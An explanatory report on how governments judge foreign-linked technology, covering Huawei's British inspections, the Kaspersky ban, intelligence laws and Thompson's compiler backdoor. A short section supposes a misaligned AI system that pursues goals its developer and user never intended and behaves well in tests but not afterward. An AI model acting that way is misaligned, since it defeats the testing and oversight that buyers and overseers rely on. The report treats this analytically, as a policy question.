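# Government suspicion of foreign-linked technology, and whether it extends to AI's own goals

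## How a product can serve someone other than its user

Foreign-linked technology is equipment, software, chips or AI models whose maker is subject to another state's laws or influence. Governments restrict it when they fear it will serve that state at the buyer's expense. Over the past decade, the United States and several of its allies have restricted network equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky and, more recently, AI models from Chinese developers. China has summoned the American chip designer Nvidia to answer questions about tracking and backdoors in its products. These disputes are part of a great-power rivalry, meaning sustained competition between major states (here mainly the United States, China and Russia) for military, economic and technological advantage.

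An AI system may pursue aims that neither its developer nor its user intended, without anyone abroad directing it. The broader question in this report is whether governments that suspect a rival's routers will also suspect such systems, including those developed in their own countries. This section starts with how any product can work against its owner.

### What the maker can still do after the sale

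Makers of phones, routers and antivirus programs keep some influence over their products after selling them, mostly for good reasons. All software has flaws, so makers send out updates to fix them, and most devices install these without anyone checking what changed. Whoever controls the updates can change what the product does, for every customer or for just one.

Antivirus software is about as exposed to this as a product can be. It needs a constant supply of signatures, the descriptions it uses to detect new malicious programs, and it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can reach every file on the machine. The US Commerce Department went through the possibilities in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), its ruling against Kaspersky. An update could carry malicious code. Kaspersky could also hold an update back, so that a chosen customer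 stays open to an attack against which everyone else has protection. (This is nastier than it sounds, since a missing update leaves no foreign code on the machine for an investigator to find.)

Machines that take part in the Kaspersky Security Network, Kaspersky's cloud service, also send the company suspicious files for analysis. According to the Bureau, the service could help collect a machine's IP address and physical location, downloaded files, some of the websites visited, running applications and account names. Kaspersky decides what counts as suspicious and can revise the criteria daily, so a search for malware could become a search for documents. Kaspersky replied that its staff in Russia see only aggregated data or data they cannot tie to a particular person. The Bureau answered that this restriction depends on internal policies, which the company's leaders can change at will.

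Remote maintenance is a more direct route. Operators of phone networks and data centres often let the supplier's engineers log in remotely to find faults, and during the session those engineers can do much of what the operator's own staff can do.

Customers have at least nominally agreed to updates, data collection and maintenance, but not to a backdoor, which is a hidden way into a product that bypasses its normal security. A kill switch, which lets someone other than the user disable the product remotely, is harder to classify as a service or a threat. The Bureau pointed to a Kaspersky licence agreement that describes a feature for locating a lost device, including by operating its camera. This feature is useful to the owner but becomes a threat if someone else controls it. A maker can also disguise a deliberate security hole as an ordinary programming mistake. Some companies build Kaspersky's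 code into products sold under their own names, so a buyer may not know whose software is on the machine.

Almost any antivirus company in the world could do almost all of this. The Internet Governance Project (2018), a group that follows internet policy, raised that objection to an earlier American ban on Kaspersky, arguing that other governments could apply the same standard to ban American software. Distinguishing Kaspersky from an American competitor requires asking who can give each company orders.

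### How a government reaches the maker

Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2017) obliges organisations and citizens to support and assist state intelligence work "according to law", and Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to demand that help. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, saw this as a move from defence to offence, because the law requires people to help gather intelligence, whereas an earlier counterespionage law required them to guard against spies. The law does not define "intelligence", give anyone an explicit right to refuse, or provide a procedure for suspending an improper demand.

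The text also supports a milder reading. Under Article 11, the agencies should collect information on foreign-backed acts that endanger China's security. Article 27 gives people a right to report abuses. Article 28 penalizes those who obstruct intelligence work with up to fifteen days' detention or criminal prosecution, so a company that merely declines to help might escape punishment. Tanner replies that the drafters never distinguished obstruction from a failure to cooperate.

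Carlsson's (2025) brief for the Swedish National China Centre, *Kinas underrättelselag*, suggests that the law's wording matters less than either reading assumes. She argues that Chinese companies could hardly refuse the security services before 2017 either, because the legal system is part of the party-state and the pressure comes more from power and custom than from any statute. She also reads the duty as extending to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese parent companies. A May 2017 draft named "enterprises" among those who must assist, but the final law mentions only "organizations". Tanner treats the change as a softening, while Carlsson thinks the drafters wanted a word broad enough to cover everybody.

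The US Department of Homeland Security commissioned a legal opinion from Peter Maggs, a law professor, who concluded that Russian law requires Kaspersky to assist the FSB, the domestic security service, and to install equipment with which the FSB could monitor the company's traffic. Kaspersky then commissioned its own opinion from Kaj Hober, a professor at Uppsala. In *Report of Prof Dr Kaj Hober*, he rejects much of what Maggs concluded. He argues that Kaspersky doesn't provide communications services, so the duties of telecoms companies don't apply to it, and he finds no obligation to install FSB equipment. But he accepts the main point, that Article 15 of the law on the FSB obliges private enterprises, Russian and foreign, to assist the service when it asks, within the limits the law sets. According to the Bureau, Kaspersky did not dispute this duty either.

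American law gives the US government comparable reach. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, the government can compel phone and internet companies to give it access to internet backbone traffic, and email providers to hand over messages from a particular address (Grayer, 2026, *FISA*). The programme collects the communications of nearly 350,000 foreign targets a year without individual warrants, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Congress kept the programme going through the spring of 2026 with short extensions. On 12 June, Tucker (2026) reported in *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* that another attempt to extend it had failed and that the authority was about to lapse.

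That fight showed a real difference from China. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026), some American carriers indicated that they might stop taking part if the law expired, because they feared liability. Their cooperation depended on a statute being in force, and, as Tanner notes, American companies do take the government to court over intelligence demands. This protects a customer in Germany or China less than it protects an American. The main reform at issue in Congress was a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' information.

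Washington can also withhold technology through export controls. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to which exporters may not send specified goods, software or technology without a licence. Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security June 24, 2024* (2024) records three additions on the day the Kaspersky ruling appeared. Updates are software, so a listing can affect products that a foreign customer already owns, which gives that customer some reason to fear a kill switch even if none was built in.

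### Why reading the code does not settle it

A suspicious government might ask a product's maker for the source code, the text that programmers write, and have experts read every line. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explains why that would not be enough. Before a computer can run a program, a compiler must translate the source code into binary, the machine instructions that the computer executes and that people can barely read. The compiler is also a program that has to be compiled, normally with an earlier version of itself. Thompson's attack exploits that loop, and he builds it up in three stages.

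He begins with a programmers' puzzle. A program can print a complete copy of its own source code, and the copy can include any amount of extra material.

Next he shows that a compiler can retain a fact its source no longer contains. His example is a symbol for the vertical tab, a layout character. The existing compiler cannot handle the symbol, so a programmer writes into the compiler's source that it stands for character number 11, and compiles it. The new binary can handle the symbol. The programmer then replaces the number with a definition that, in effect, the symbol means whatever the symbol means. This version compiles properly, and so does every later one, although the number 11 no longer appears in the source.

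In the last stage, the attack itself, Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the password-checking login program, it made that program accept an extra password of his choosing. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration. Whenever the compiler compiled its own source, it inserted both alterations into the result, using the self-copying trick from the first stage. After compiling this version once and installing the binary, he could delete both alterations from the source. The source of both programs would then be clean, but every compiler that binary built from it would still contain both alterations.

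Thompson concluded that nobody can trust code they did not entirely create themselves. The same trick would work in lower layers, down to a chip's microcode, and would be harder to find in each lower layer.

Thompson's argument shows that reading source code is not enough to detect a tampered compiler, but other tests can still work. A note on an annotated copy of his lecture cites one from a later PhD dissertation. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect binary. A tampered binary will not match unless the second compiler hides the same trick. Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, took from the lecture the more practical lesson that we should treat important systems as untrustworthy and put independent limits on what they can do, roughly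 as banks do with their own cashiers.

### Judging by origin and judging by conduct

Thompson suggested another solution in his subtitle: "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software." This is a classic argument for judging by origin, or deciding whether to trust a product based on who makes it and which government can command the maker. Judging by conduct means deciding based on what the product does when someone inspects, tests or uses it.

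Thompson was thinking of programmers, but governments have applied the idea to suppliers under another country's jurisdiction. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024) covers technology from suppliers that a foreign adversary owns, controls or can direct, or that fall under its jurisdiction. The department reviews transactions case by case, so being covered by the rule does not in itself mean a ban, but a supplier's origin determines whether it faces review.

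Judging a product by its origin is crude, because it treats a company whose government has never asked it for anything the same as one that works for the security services, and it lets domestic products escape scrutiny. Judging by conduct has a different problem. A product that will misbehave only on command looks exactly like one that never will, and an inspection covers only the version inspected. People who disagree about a particular ban often disagree about which method to use. The Internet Governance Project objected that the court record contained no evidence that Kaspersky had actually cooperated with the Russian government. Six years later, the Bureau considered it enough that Russia could use the software to do harm.

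### A foreign government, the supplier, or the system itself

A tool can also serve its supplier against the user's interests with no government involved. The extra password in Thompson's example would have let in Thompson himself. A supplier may collect data for its own profit, or refuse to let a customer use a product in ways the supplier dislikes. The technical methods are largely the same when a foreign government is the beneficiary, because it will usually act through the supplier. A contract or a lawsuit may be enough to restrain a supplier acting in its own interest, but neither helps much when the supplier cannot refuse its own government, so buyers look for a supplier in another country.

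An AI system could also act on goals that neither its developer nor its user intended. Researchers call such a system misaligned. It needs no secret route in, because the user has already given it access in order to get work done. No law or government order would reveal its goals, and the developer may be unaware of them too. Buying from a domestic company does not in itself protect against this. A system's origin may still be some indication of how careful its developer is, but the buyer has to rely mostly on the system's conduct, and a system that behaves well in tests may not continue to do so afterwards.

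### Two claims about rivalry

One claim is that rivalry makes states notice real risks they would otherwise ignore. Remote updates and privileged access are dangerous whoever controls them, but perhaps states only look into them when they fear an enemy might be in control. A competing claim is that rivalry gives states a motive to allege risks regardless of the evidence, because a ban hurts the rival and helps domestic firms.

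If Carlsson is right that the duty to assist already existed in practice, China's intelligence law of June 2017 barely changed the danger. Yet other countries responded by scrutinising Chinese companies and citizens in general, according to *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. It is hard to tell whether the published text alerted governments to an exposure they had overlooked or just gave them something to cite.

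Both claims can hold at once, even within one decision, and secrecy muddies the record, since a government may have evidence that it will not publish. Some observations would still favour one over the other:

- Whether the judgement moves with the evidence. If governments are responding to real risk, restrictions should follow technical findings or intelligence, and should loosen when a supplier closes the route in question. Restrictions that follow the state of diplomatic relations, or that negotiators trade away for concessions elsewhere, point to the second claim.
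- Whether the same weakness gets the same treatment in a product from home or from an ally.
- What countries with little stake in the rivalry conclude when they examine the same product.
- Whether independent investigators later confirm a danger that nobody was looking for until the rivalry drew attention to it.

An AI system built at home that acts against its instructions is a further test, and in some ways a cleaner one, because raising the alarm about it would not hurt a rival. If rivalry has made governments more alert to untrustworthy technology in general, they should respond to such a system roughly in proportion to the evidence. If they respond much less than they would to a foreign product with less evidence against it, that supports the second claim but does not prove it, because rivalry may make a state more alert to real dangers only when they come from rivals.

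## Huawei: why inspecting the equipment did not settle the question

Huawei makes the equipment phone companies use to build their networks, including the radio units on masts, the switches behind them and the software that runs both. Ren Zhengfei, a former engineer in the Chinese army, founded the company in Shenzhen in 1987, and by the 2010s it was one of the largest suppliers in the world. Governments have probably studied it harder than any other foreign supplier. They have questioned its executives, examined its source code and recompiled some of its software. They still reached different decisions, and Britain changed its own within six months.

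### What the House committee asked

In February 2011, after American officials had objected to one of its acquisitions, Huawei published an open letter inviting the US government to investigate it. The House Intelligence Committee did so, and included ZTE, a smaller Chinese manufacturer. Rogers and Ruppersberger (2012), in *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues Posed by Chinese Telecommunications*, put the case in the language of a criminal trial: China has the means, opportunity and motive to use telecoms companies for malicious purposes. (Mike Rogers chaired the committee and Dutch Ruppersberger was its senior Democrat.)

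The House committee asked mostly about the companies rather than their products. Investigators wanted to know who controlled the companies, how they financed themselves, what they sold to Iran and what the Communist Party committee inside each one did. They interviewed executives, travelled to Shenzhen, asked for documents and held a public hearing. Huawei acknowledged having a party committee and pointed out that Chinese law requires one, but it did not explain to the investigators' satisfaction which decisions the party committee influenced. The House committee concluded that neither company could be trusted to be free of foreign state influence. It recommended that government systems exclude their equipment, that regulators block their acquisitions in the United States, and that private companies look for other suppliers.

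None of this showed that Huawei had spied on anyone. The public version of the report documented no backdoor. It mentioned, without details, odd incidents that American companies had noticed with the equipment, and the committee put further information in a classified annex. The investigators had not taken the equipment apart, and they admitted that a congressional committee lacked the expertise to do so. The public case therefore rested on capability, motive and the company's refusal to answer questions. That refusal is some evidence, but a Chinese executive who describes the party's role in his company to a foreign legislature may get into trouble at home whether or not the company spies.

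Huawei replied that the committee had "failed to provide clear information or evidence" for its concerns, according to Out-Law's *Chinese telecoms firms pose national security risk, US intelligence committee claims*. In a reply that Converge Digest printed, ZTE said the committee had looked at where vendors were located instead of whether their equipment was secure, and had left out the Western vendors whose Chinese manufacturing partners supplied most of the equipment in American networks. ZTE wanted independent checks of every vendor.

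The committee had considered such checks and thought they might create a false sense of security. A vendor that pays for its own evaluation has some influence over the evaluator, the products contain too much code to examine fully, and they change after the examination. By then Britain had been trying this kind of checking for two years.

### Britain's evaluation centre

Huawei's equipment was already in British networks, so the government looked for a way to manage the risk of keeping it. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010 and later moved to larger premises in Banbury, Oxfordshire. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, Huawei owned the centre, but its 38 staff needed the same vetting as members of the British intelligence services. Ernst & Young audited it every year to check that Huawei's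 headquarters in China was not interfering, and found no major concerns. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired HCSEC's Oversight Board, with a Huawei executive as his deputy.

The centre could hold all of Huawei's source code. Each year its staff, the NCSC and the phone operators agreed which products to examine, aiming to cover every relevant one at least once every two years. The analysts relied on tools that scan the whole code, since so small a team could not read it all. In 2018 they completed 39 evaluations of individual products and three of whole systems as an operator had deployed them. When they found a flaw, they normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. (On one occasion in 2019 the British delayed giving Huawei the full details until they had dealt with the risk to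 their own networks.)

Inspecting source code is of little use to an operator unless its network runs the software built from that code. This is a more ordinary version of Thompson's problem with compilers. The centre therefore also tried to demonstrate "binary equivalence" by building a product from the source code and comparing the result with the version Huawei had released in China. By the time of the 2019 report, Huawei had supplied four products for this test. The centre had managed a repeatable build of one, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions that the operators did not have. Work on the other three was unfinished.

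Eight years after the centre opened, the Board advised that it was not possible to be confident that the source code examined there was the code behind the software in British networks. The cause appeared to be untidiness rather than concealment. Huawei compiled its products on virtual machines that still contained source code and leftover files from earlier builds, and some of its tools were so old that they could produce different output from the same input.

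The code was also poor. HCSEC compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the second of which was supposed to benefit from Huawei's improvements. The first contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common library for encrypting traffic, in four versions. The second had six copies but still appeared to contain code vulnerable to ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

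Huawei's internal rules also told programmers to use safe versions of the functions that copy data in memory, because the unsafe ones can let an attacker write beyond the space available. About 11% of the direct calls to one family of these functions used the unsafe versions. Elsewhere, programmers had redefined the names of safe functions to call unsafe ones, so that anyone checking the code would think it complied. The Board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

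HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018. An attacker who knew of them and could reach the equipment might have been able to read users' traffic or disable part of a network. Yet the NCSC did not believe the defects resulted from Chinese state interference. It attributed them to poor basic engineering, and noted that a range of attackers could exploit them. The Board offered only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risk in the long term.

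The NCSC's judgement covers only the defects that the centre found, and even for those it cannot be certain, because a deliberate flaw can look like a mistake. The judgement is still plausible, since seventy copies of the same library suggest haste, and a spy would not have needed them. But the origin of a flaw may not matter very much to a British operator, because Chinese state hackers, or any others, could exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a planted one.

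Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said the report attested that the company's equipment had no backdoors (Huawei, 2019). The Board had not said this, and could hardly have, since it could not match the code to the installed product. Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering, although it had rejected many of the same findings in 2016, and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improvements. The Board called this a proposed budget "for as yet unspecified activities".

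A year later, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) described some progress. HCSEC had matched eight product builds to their source code. But Huawei still treated each match as a special project, and Britain's four operators were running five versions of its 5G base station, all of which HCSEC had to analyse. During 2019 HCSEC also found critical vulnerabilities in broadband equipment software that handles traffic from users. Huawei fixed them but introduced another major problem in the process. The NCSC did not know of anyone exploiting these flaws in Britain, and it again did not believe that the Chinese state was behind them.

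### How much a clean inspection is worth

Guo Ping argues, in effect, that experts looked for backdoors and found none. An example with invented numbers shows how much that should change anyone's mind. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a product contains a planted flaw, that an inspection would find such a flaw 20% of the time, and that inspectors never report one where there is none.

Take 1,000 products like this. A hundred have a planted flaw. Inspectors catch 20 of those and pass 80. They also pass all 900 honest products, so 980 products get a clean result, and 80 of the 980 have a planted flaw. As a formula:

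P(flaw | clean inspection) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.08 / 0.98 ≈ 8.2%

The inspection has lowered the probability from 10% to about 8.2%. The result depends heavily on how suspicious people were beforehand and how good the inspection is, as these further invented cases show:

| Probability before inspection | After a clean inspection that finds 20% of planted flaws | After a clean inspection that finds 90% |
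|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 44.4% | 9.1% |

A clean result from a weak inspection does not show that Huawei is innocent, but it does not support Huawei's critics either. It slightly lowered the probability of a backdoor, and the remaining 8.2% comes entirely from the 10% that the critics assumed at the start. If they had no good grounds for the 10%, the inspectors' failure to rule out a backdoor does not provide any. Two people who start at 1% and 50% will still be far apart after reading the same report, and both may have reasoned correctly.

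More inspections would help if each had an independent chance of finding the flaw. Ten clean results would then lower the 10% to about 1.2%. But inspectors who use the same tools tend to miss the same things each time, so ten years of inspection by one centre would lower it much less.

Nobody knows HCSEC's real detection rate. Its analysts were evidently good at finding bugs, but a bug is weak evidence of intent if it would turn up equally often in products from honest and dishonest vendors. These figures also cover only flaws already present in a product, and inspectors cannot examine updates that Huawei has not written yet.

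### Australia and the edge of the network

Australia's case was mainly about updates and future orders. In August 2018 the government told phone companies that using vendors likely to be subject to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" could leave a 5G network open to interference. Ministers did not name Huawei, but the company announced that the government had banned it and ZTE.

Operators had previously limited the risk from a supplier they had doubts about by dividing the network in two. The core contains the computers that identify customers, route their traffic and store sensitive information about them. The edge consists mainly of masts and radio equipment that connect phones to the core. An operator could buy the core from a supplier it trusted and the edge from Huawei, because a hostile supplier could do less damage at the edge.

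The Australian government argued that 5G undermines this division. Much of a 5G network is software that can run on general-purpose computers in many places, and operators move sensitive functions out of the core and closer to the customer to gain speed. Mike Burgess, who then ran the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, said that October that the distinction between core and edge collapses in 5G, so a threat anywhere in the network is a threat to all of it. The government said it had found no combination of technical controls that would reduce the risk enough.

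Simeon Gilding, who had led the agency's offensive cyber work, later explained how its staff reached this view. They asked what they could do to a 5G network if they could give orders to its supplier, as Chinese agencies can under the 2017 intelligence law, and whether anyone could stop them. They wrote pages of possible defences and decided that none would keep out a capable state.

Huawei replied that it had supplied wireless technology in Australia safely for close to 15 years. This did not answer Gilding's colleagues, who had started by assuming a supplier under orders, so no record of good behaviour could have changed their conclusion. The weakness of their method is that it does not establish how likely such orders are. The NCSC's experts also disagreed with the engineering. They argued that core functions remain core wherever an operator puts them, and that a well-designed network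 could still keep Huawei away from them.

### Britain's two decisions in 2020

On 28 January 2020 the British government acted on its experts' view and classed Huawei as a "high risk vendor", partly because of Chinese law and partly because of the engineering defects. It excluded Huawei from the core of 5G networks and from sensitive places such as nuclear sites and military bases. Elsewhere, operators could use Huawei for up to 35% of the edge of the network. The government worried about depending on too few suppliers. Without Huawei, British operators would in practice have had to choose between Ericsson and Nokia, and a serious fault in either company's equipment could have affected much of the country. The US government had pressed for a complete ban and was unhappy with the decision.

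The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but Huawei could get around many of the restrictions because it designed its own chips and had a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufacture them. On 15 May 2020 the Commerce Department extended its controls to chips made abroad from Huawei's designs with American software or machinery. Practically every advanced chip factory used American machinery, so these factories now needed an American licence to supply Huawei with chips it had designed.

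The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around different chips and design tools, and that Britain could no longer be confident of managing the security of the redesigned products. Britain's limited assurance had rested on years of getting to know the existing equipment. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that Huawei had begun replacing American components even before the May rule, and that early signs suggested the centre would need to put more effort into analysing hardware and might be able to cover fewer products. American sanctions had also made it harder for HCSEC to get some of its testing tools, because the centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which the United States had put on the Entity List as well.

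On 14 July the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year, and ordered them to remove existing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The Board had no part in the decision. The government estimated that its decisions on Huawei that year would delay 5G by two to three years in total and cost up to £2 billion.

No inspector had announced finding a backdoor between January and July. The technical argument was reasonable, since equipment that is harder to check is riskier to buy, but an American measure against Huawei had made the equipment harder to check. The government also faced political pressure. In March, 38 Conservative MPs had rebelled against it over Huawei, and relations with Beijing had worsened over Hong Kong. Huawei said that the ban was about American trade policy, not security. This is too simple, because the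 NCSC had a real problem with the new chips, although American policy had caused it.

### The cost of acting late

After the 2012 report, the largest American carriers avoided Huawei, while many small rural ones kept buying its equipment, which was cheap and still legal. Congress barred federal agencies from buying it only in August 2018. In November 2019 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, stopped carriers from spending federal subsidies on it, and in March 2020 Congress passed a law to pay smaller carriers to remove what they had installed. The FCC stopped approving new Huawei and ZTE equipment in 2022.

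Huawei challenged these measures in court. In February 2020, a federal judge in Texas dismissed its claim that Congress had in effect punished it without trial. An appeals court upheld the FCC's subsidy rule the following year. Neither ruling depended on whether the equipment contained a backdoor.

Congress gave the removal programme $1.9 billion in December 2020. The FCC accepted about $4.98 billion in costs from carriers' applications, which left a shortfall of $3.08 billion. In July 2022 it told carriers they would get roughly 40 cents for every dollar of approved costs. Some could not start the work with that funding, and others could not finish. In May 2024 the FCC's chairwoman told Congress that about 40% of recipients said they could not complete the work without more money. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion and repay it from a future auction of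 radio frequencies. By then American officials were dealing with Chinese hackers who had broken into several of the biggest carriers without needing Huawei equipment.

It took twelve years from the committee's warning to full funding for the removal, and in the meantime carriers kept using equipment that Washington had officially called a threat. Removal would have cost much less if Congress had acted in 2012, but Congress would have been acting on a report that described no backdoor. Waiting for better evidence has produced little of it in public, and it is no clearer now than it was then whether these rural networks ever contained a backdoor.

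### Europe's move towards a binding rule, and its retreat

The European Union at first left decisions about 5G suppliers to national governments. In January 2020 the member states agreed on a 5G security "toolbox", which recommended that each assess its suppliers and keep high-risk ones away from the most sensitive parts of its network. By June 2023 only ten of the 27 had used their powers to restrict such suppliers. Some countries kept Huawei equipment because it was expensive to replace, according to Free Malaysia Today's *EU’s plan to phase out high-risk tech draws fire from China’s Huawei* (2026).

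On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act. The Commission cited a changed geopolitical landscape and states that were developing ways to disrupt Europe's economy. The revision would make the toolbox's advice on mobile networks mandatory (Help Net Security, *EU tightens cybersecurity rules for tech supply chains*, 2026). One motive was Spain's decision to award fibre-optic services to Huawei, according to NewsGhana's *Spain Resists EU Power to Bar Chinese Tech Suppliers* (2026).

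Under the proposal, the Commission could designate a foreign country as a cybersecurity concern and then class suppliers under that country's control as high-risk. According to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026), these suppliers would automatically lose access to EU funding, public procurement and standard-setting, and their customers might have to remove equipment they had bought lawfully. The proposal covered 18 sectors, from electricity to medical devices. Mobile operators would have 36 months to phase out key components after the list of suppliers appeared. Restrictions would first require a formal risk assessment, which the Commission or any three member states could start.

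The Commission did not name China. Huawei objected that the plan would exclude suppliers by "country of origin, rather than factual evidence and technical standards", which it said violated EU legal principles and world trade rules. China's foreign ministry said that Chinese companies had never endangered Europe's security. In formal comments, China's commerce ministry asked the EU to delete the provisions on countries of concern and on "non-technical risks", meaning dangers that come from a supplier's circumstances rather than from faults in its product. Without those provisions, Europe would have judged suppliers by their conduct alone, as Britain had tried to do.

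Several member states also objected, mostly over who should decide. The Council, where the governments negotiate, recorded in a progress report of 22 May 2026 that they wanted a clearer method for identifying high-risk suppliers. Several asked the Council's lawyers whether the EU had the power to do this, because the treaties leave national security to each state. An adviser to the EU's highest court had recently taken a similar view of those limits in a case brought by Elisa Eesti, an Estonian phone operator. Spain supported the revision in principle but wanted to choose for itself which suppliers to exclude, on technical criteria. National choices could be uneven, however. Spain had cancelled one fibre-optic contract because of Huawei equipment while awarding Chinese firms other contracts for sensitive security infrastructure.

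Governments also wanted to loosen the 36-month deadline, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*, so that it could vary with the level of risk, the state of the network and the alternatives available. In October the chief executives of 17 European operators warned that compulsory removal could drain the money they needed for 5G and 6G and disrupt services. (The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026) was happy to pass this on. The operators do have an obvious interest in keeping cheap equipment, but they would also have to do the replacing.)

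In the last week of November 2026 the governments dropped the power to designate countries. According to Politico's reporting, summarised in TechCentral.ie's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*, they feared economic retaliation from Beijing. The Netherlands had already urged its partners to consider possible reprisals, and the decision came shortly after the EU and China reached a deal on imports of Chinese electric cars, as Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΕΕ* (2026) noted. None of these accounts mentions a new finding about the equipment. Doubts about the legal basis may have played a part, but the restriction changed with relations with China, which counts in favour of the view that rivalry, more than evidence, determines the level of suspicion. The shift towards leniency is consistent with that view, because a state that fears retaliation from a rival has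 a motive to play a risk down.

Under the revision, regulators would still be able to ban individual companies, including Huawei, and remove their equipment. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reported that Chinese manufacturers remained exposed to restrictions in critical infrastructure. The text also keeps non-technical risks from foreign countries in the EU-wide assessments of each sector, so a supplier's origin would still count even if the country were not named. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, thought that refusing to name adversaries would weaken Europe's influence. As of early December, the revision was not yet law.

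European industry groups have since proposed a narrower rule, according to InfoCom's *Κλαδικοί φορείς ζητούν αξιολόγηση κινδύνου πριν από αποκλεισμούς προμηθευτών* (2026). The groups represent phone operators, carmakers, cloud providers and electricity distributors, among others. They want restrictions based on a supplier's identity to apply only to components that the supplier can still access, update or influence after installation, and they want suppliers excluded only where milder measures are not enough. A buyer could then keep a Chinese part that nobody can reach from outside. The rule would not help Huawei much with base stations, which need updates for as long as they are in service.

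## Kaspersky: banning software because of the access it needs

Kaspersky did not share Huawei's reputation for careless engineering. Natalya and Eugene Kaspersky founded the Moscow-based company in 1997, and its researchers became known for exposing hackers, including groups with suspected links to Russian intelligence. By 2024 it had over 400 million users, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024). The bureau based its ruling that year on whether Russia could use the software to harm the United States, not on how well the software protected its users.

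### Spying with a virus scanner's normal functions

An antivirus program needs privileges at least as high as those of the malware it has to remove. It also receives regular updates and uploads suspicious files, and together these capabilities are enough for espionage.

A spy inside the company who wants documents about a weapons programme could write a signature that matches the programme's code name instead of malicious code. The next update would deliver it to customers' machines. When the scanner finds a document containing the name, it classes the document as suspicious and uploads it to the company's server, where the spy can read it. The spy doesn't need a backdoor, and the customer has little chance of noticing because the upload looks like any other. Basic Thinking's *BSI warnt vor russischer Antivirensoftware Kaspersky* (2022) reported that Germany's federal cybersecurity agency,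 the BSI, called the software's connection to the maker's servers permanent, encrypted and uncheckable.

The Bureau also pointed out that Kaspersky's scanning gives it early knowledge of flaws in other companies' software and a list of the machines running that software. A hacking unit with both would know whom to attack and how, even if no one had touched the customers' files and Kaspersky had sent out no malicious code.

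### The files on a home computer

In October 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers working for the Russian government had stolen classified material that a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, had put on his home computer. The hackers had apparently located it through his Kaspersky antivirus software. Five days later the New York Times reported that the Americans had learned of this from Israeli intelligence officers, who had broken into Kaspersky's network and watched Russian hackers use the company's software to search for the code names of American intelligence programmes. Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources, and neither the American nor the Israeli government published the evidence.

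Kaspersky investigated and agreed that its software had copied American secrets. According to the company, the software detected hacking tools on a home computer in the United States in 2014. They belonged to the Equation Group, Kaspersky's name for a team that most outside experts believe is part of the NSA. The user then switched the antivirus off to run a tool for activating a pirated copy of Microsoft Office, and that tool contained malware. When he switched the antivirus back on, it found more Equation tools in an archive and uploaded the whole archive. An analyst opened it, saw source code and documents with classification markings, and told Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered the files deleted. The company said it had shared them with nobody, and that other hackers could have entered the machine through the pirated software.

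Kaspersky also looked for signatures that searched for secret documents. It found one containing the word "secret", which it said an analyst had written to catch a spying program that stole files with such names. This explanation may well be true, but a signature written by a spy could look much the same.

Press reports identified the user as Nghia Hoang Pho, an NSA employee. He pleaded guilty that December to keeping classified material at home, and a judge later sentenced him to five and a half years in prison.

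Outsiders cannot tell which account of the theft is right, and the accounts differ on the important question of whether Russian intelligence got the files through Kaspersky. But even in Kaspersky's version, the software was working as designed when it sent classified American documents to a Russian company, and there is only that company's word that they went no further.

### The directive and the statute

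The US government had acted three weeks before the first of these reports. American officials had voiced concern about Kaspersky since around the start of 2017. At a Senate hearing that spring, Marco Rubio asked the heads of six intelligence agencies whether they would install the software on their own computers, and all six said no.

On 13 September 2017, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Elaine Duke, ordered civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky products from their systems. CISA's *BOD 17-01* gave agencies 30 days to find the products and 60 days to write a removal plan, and required them to begin removal after 90 days. The directive did not cover national security systems or Kaspersky code inside other companies' products.

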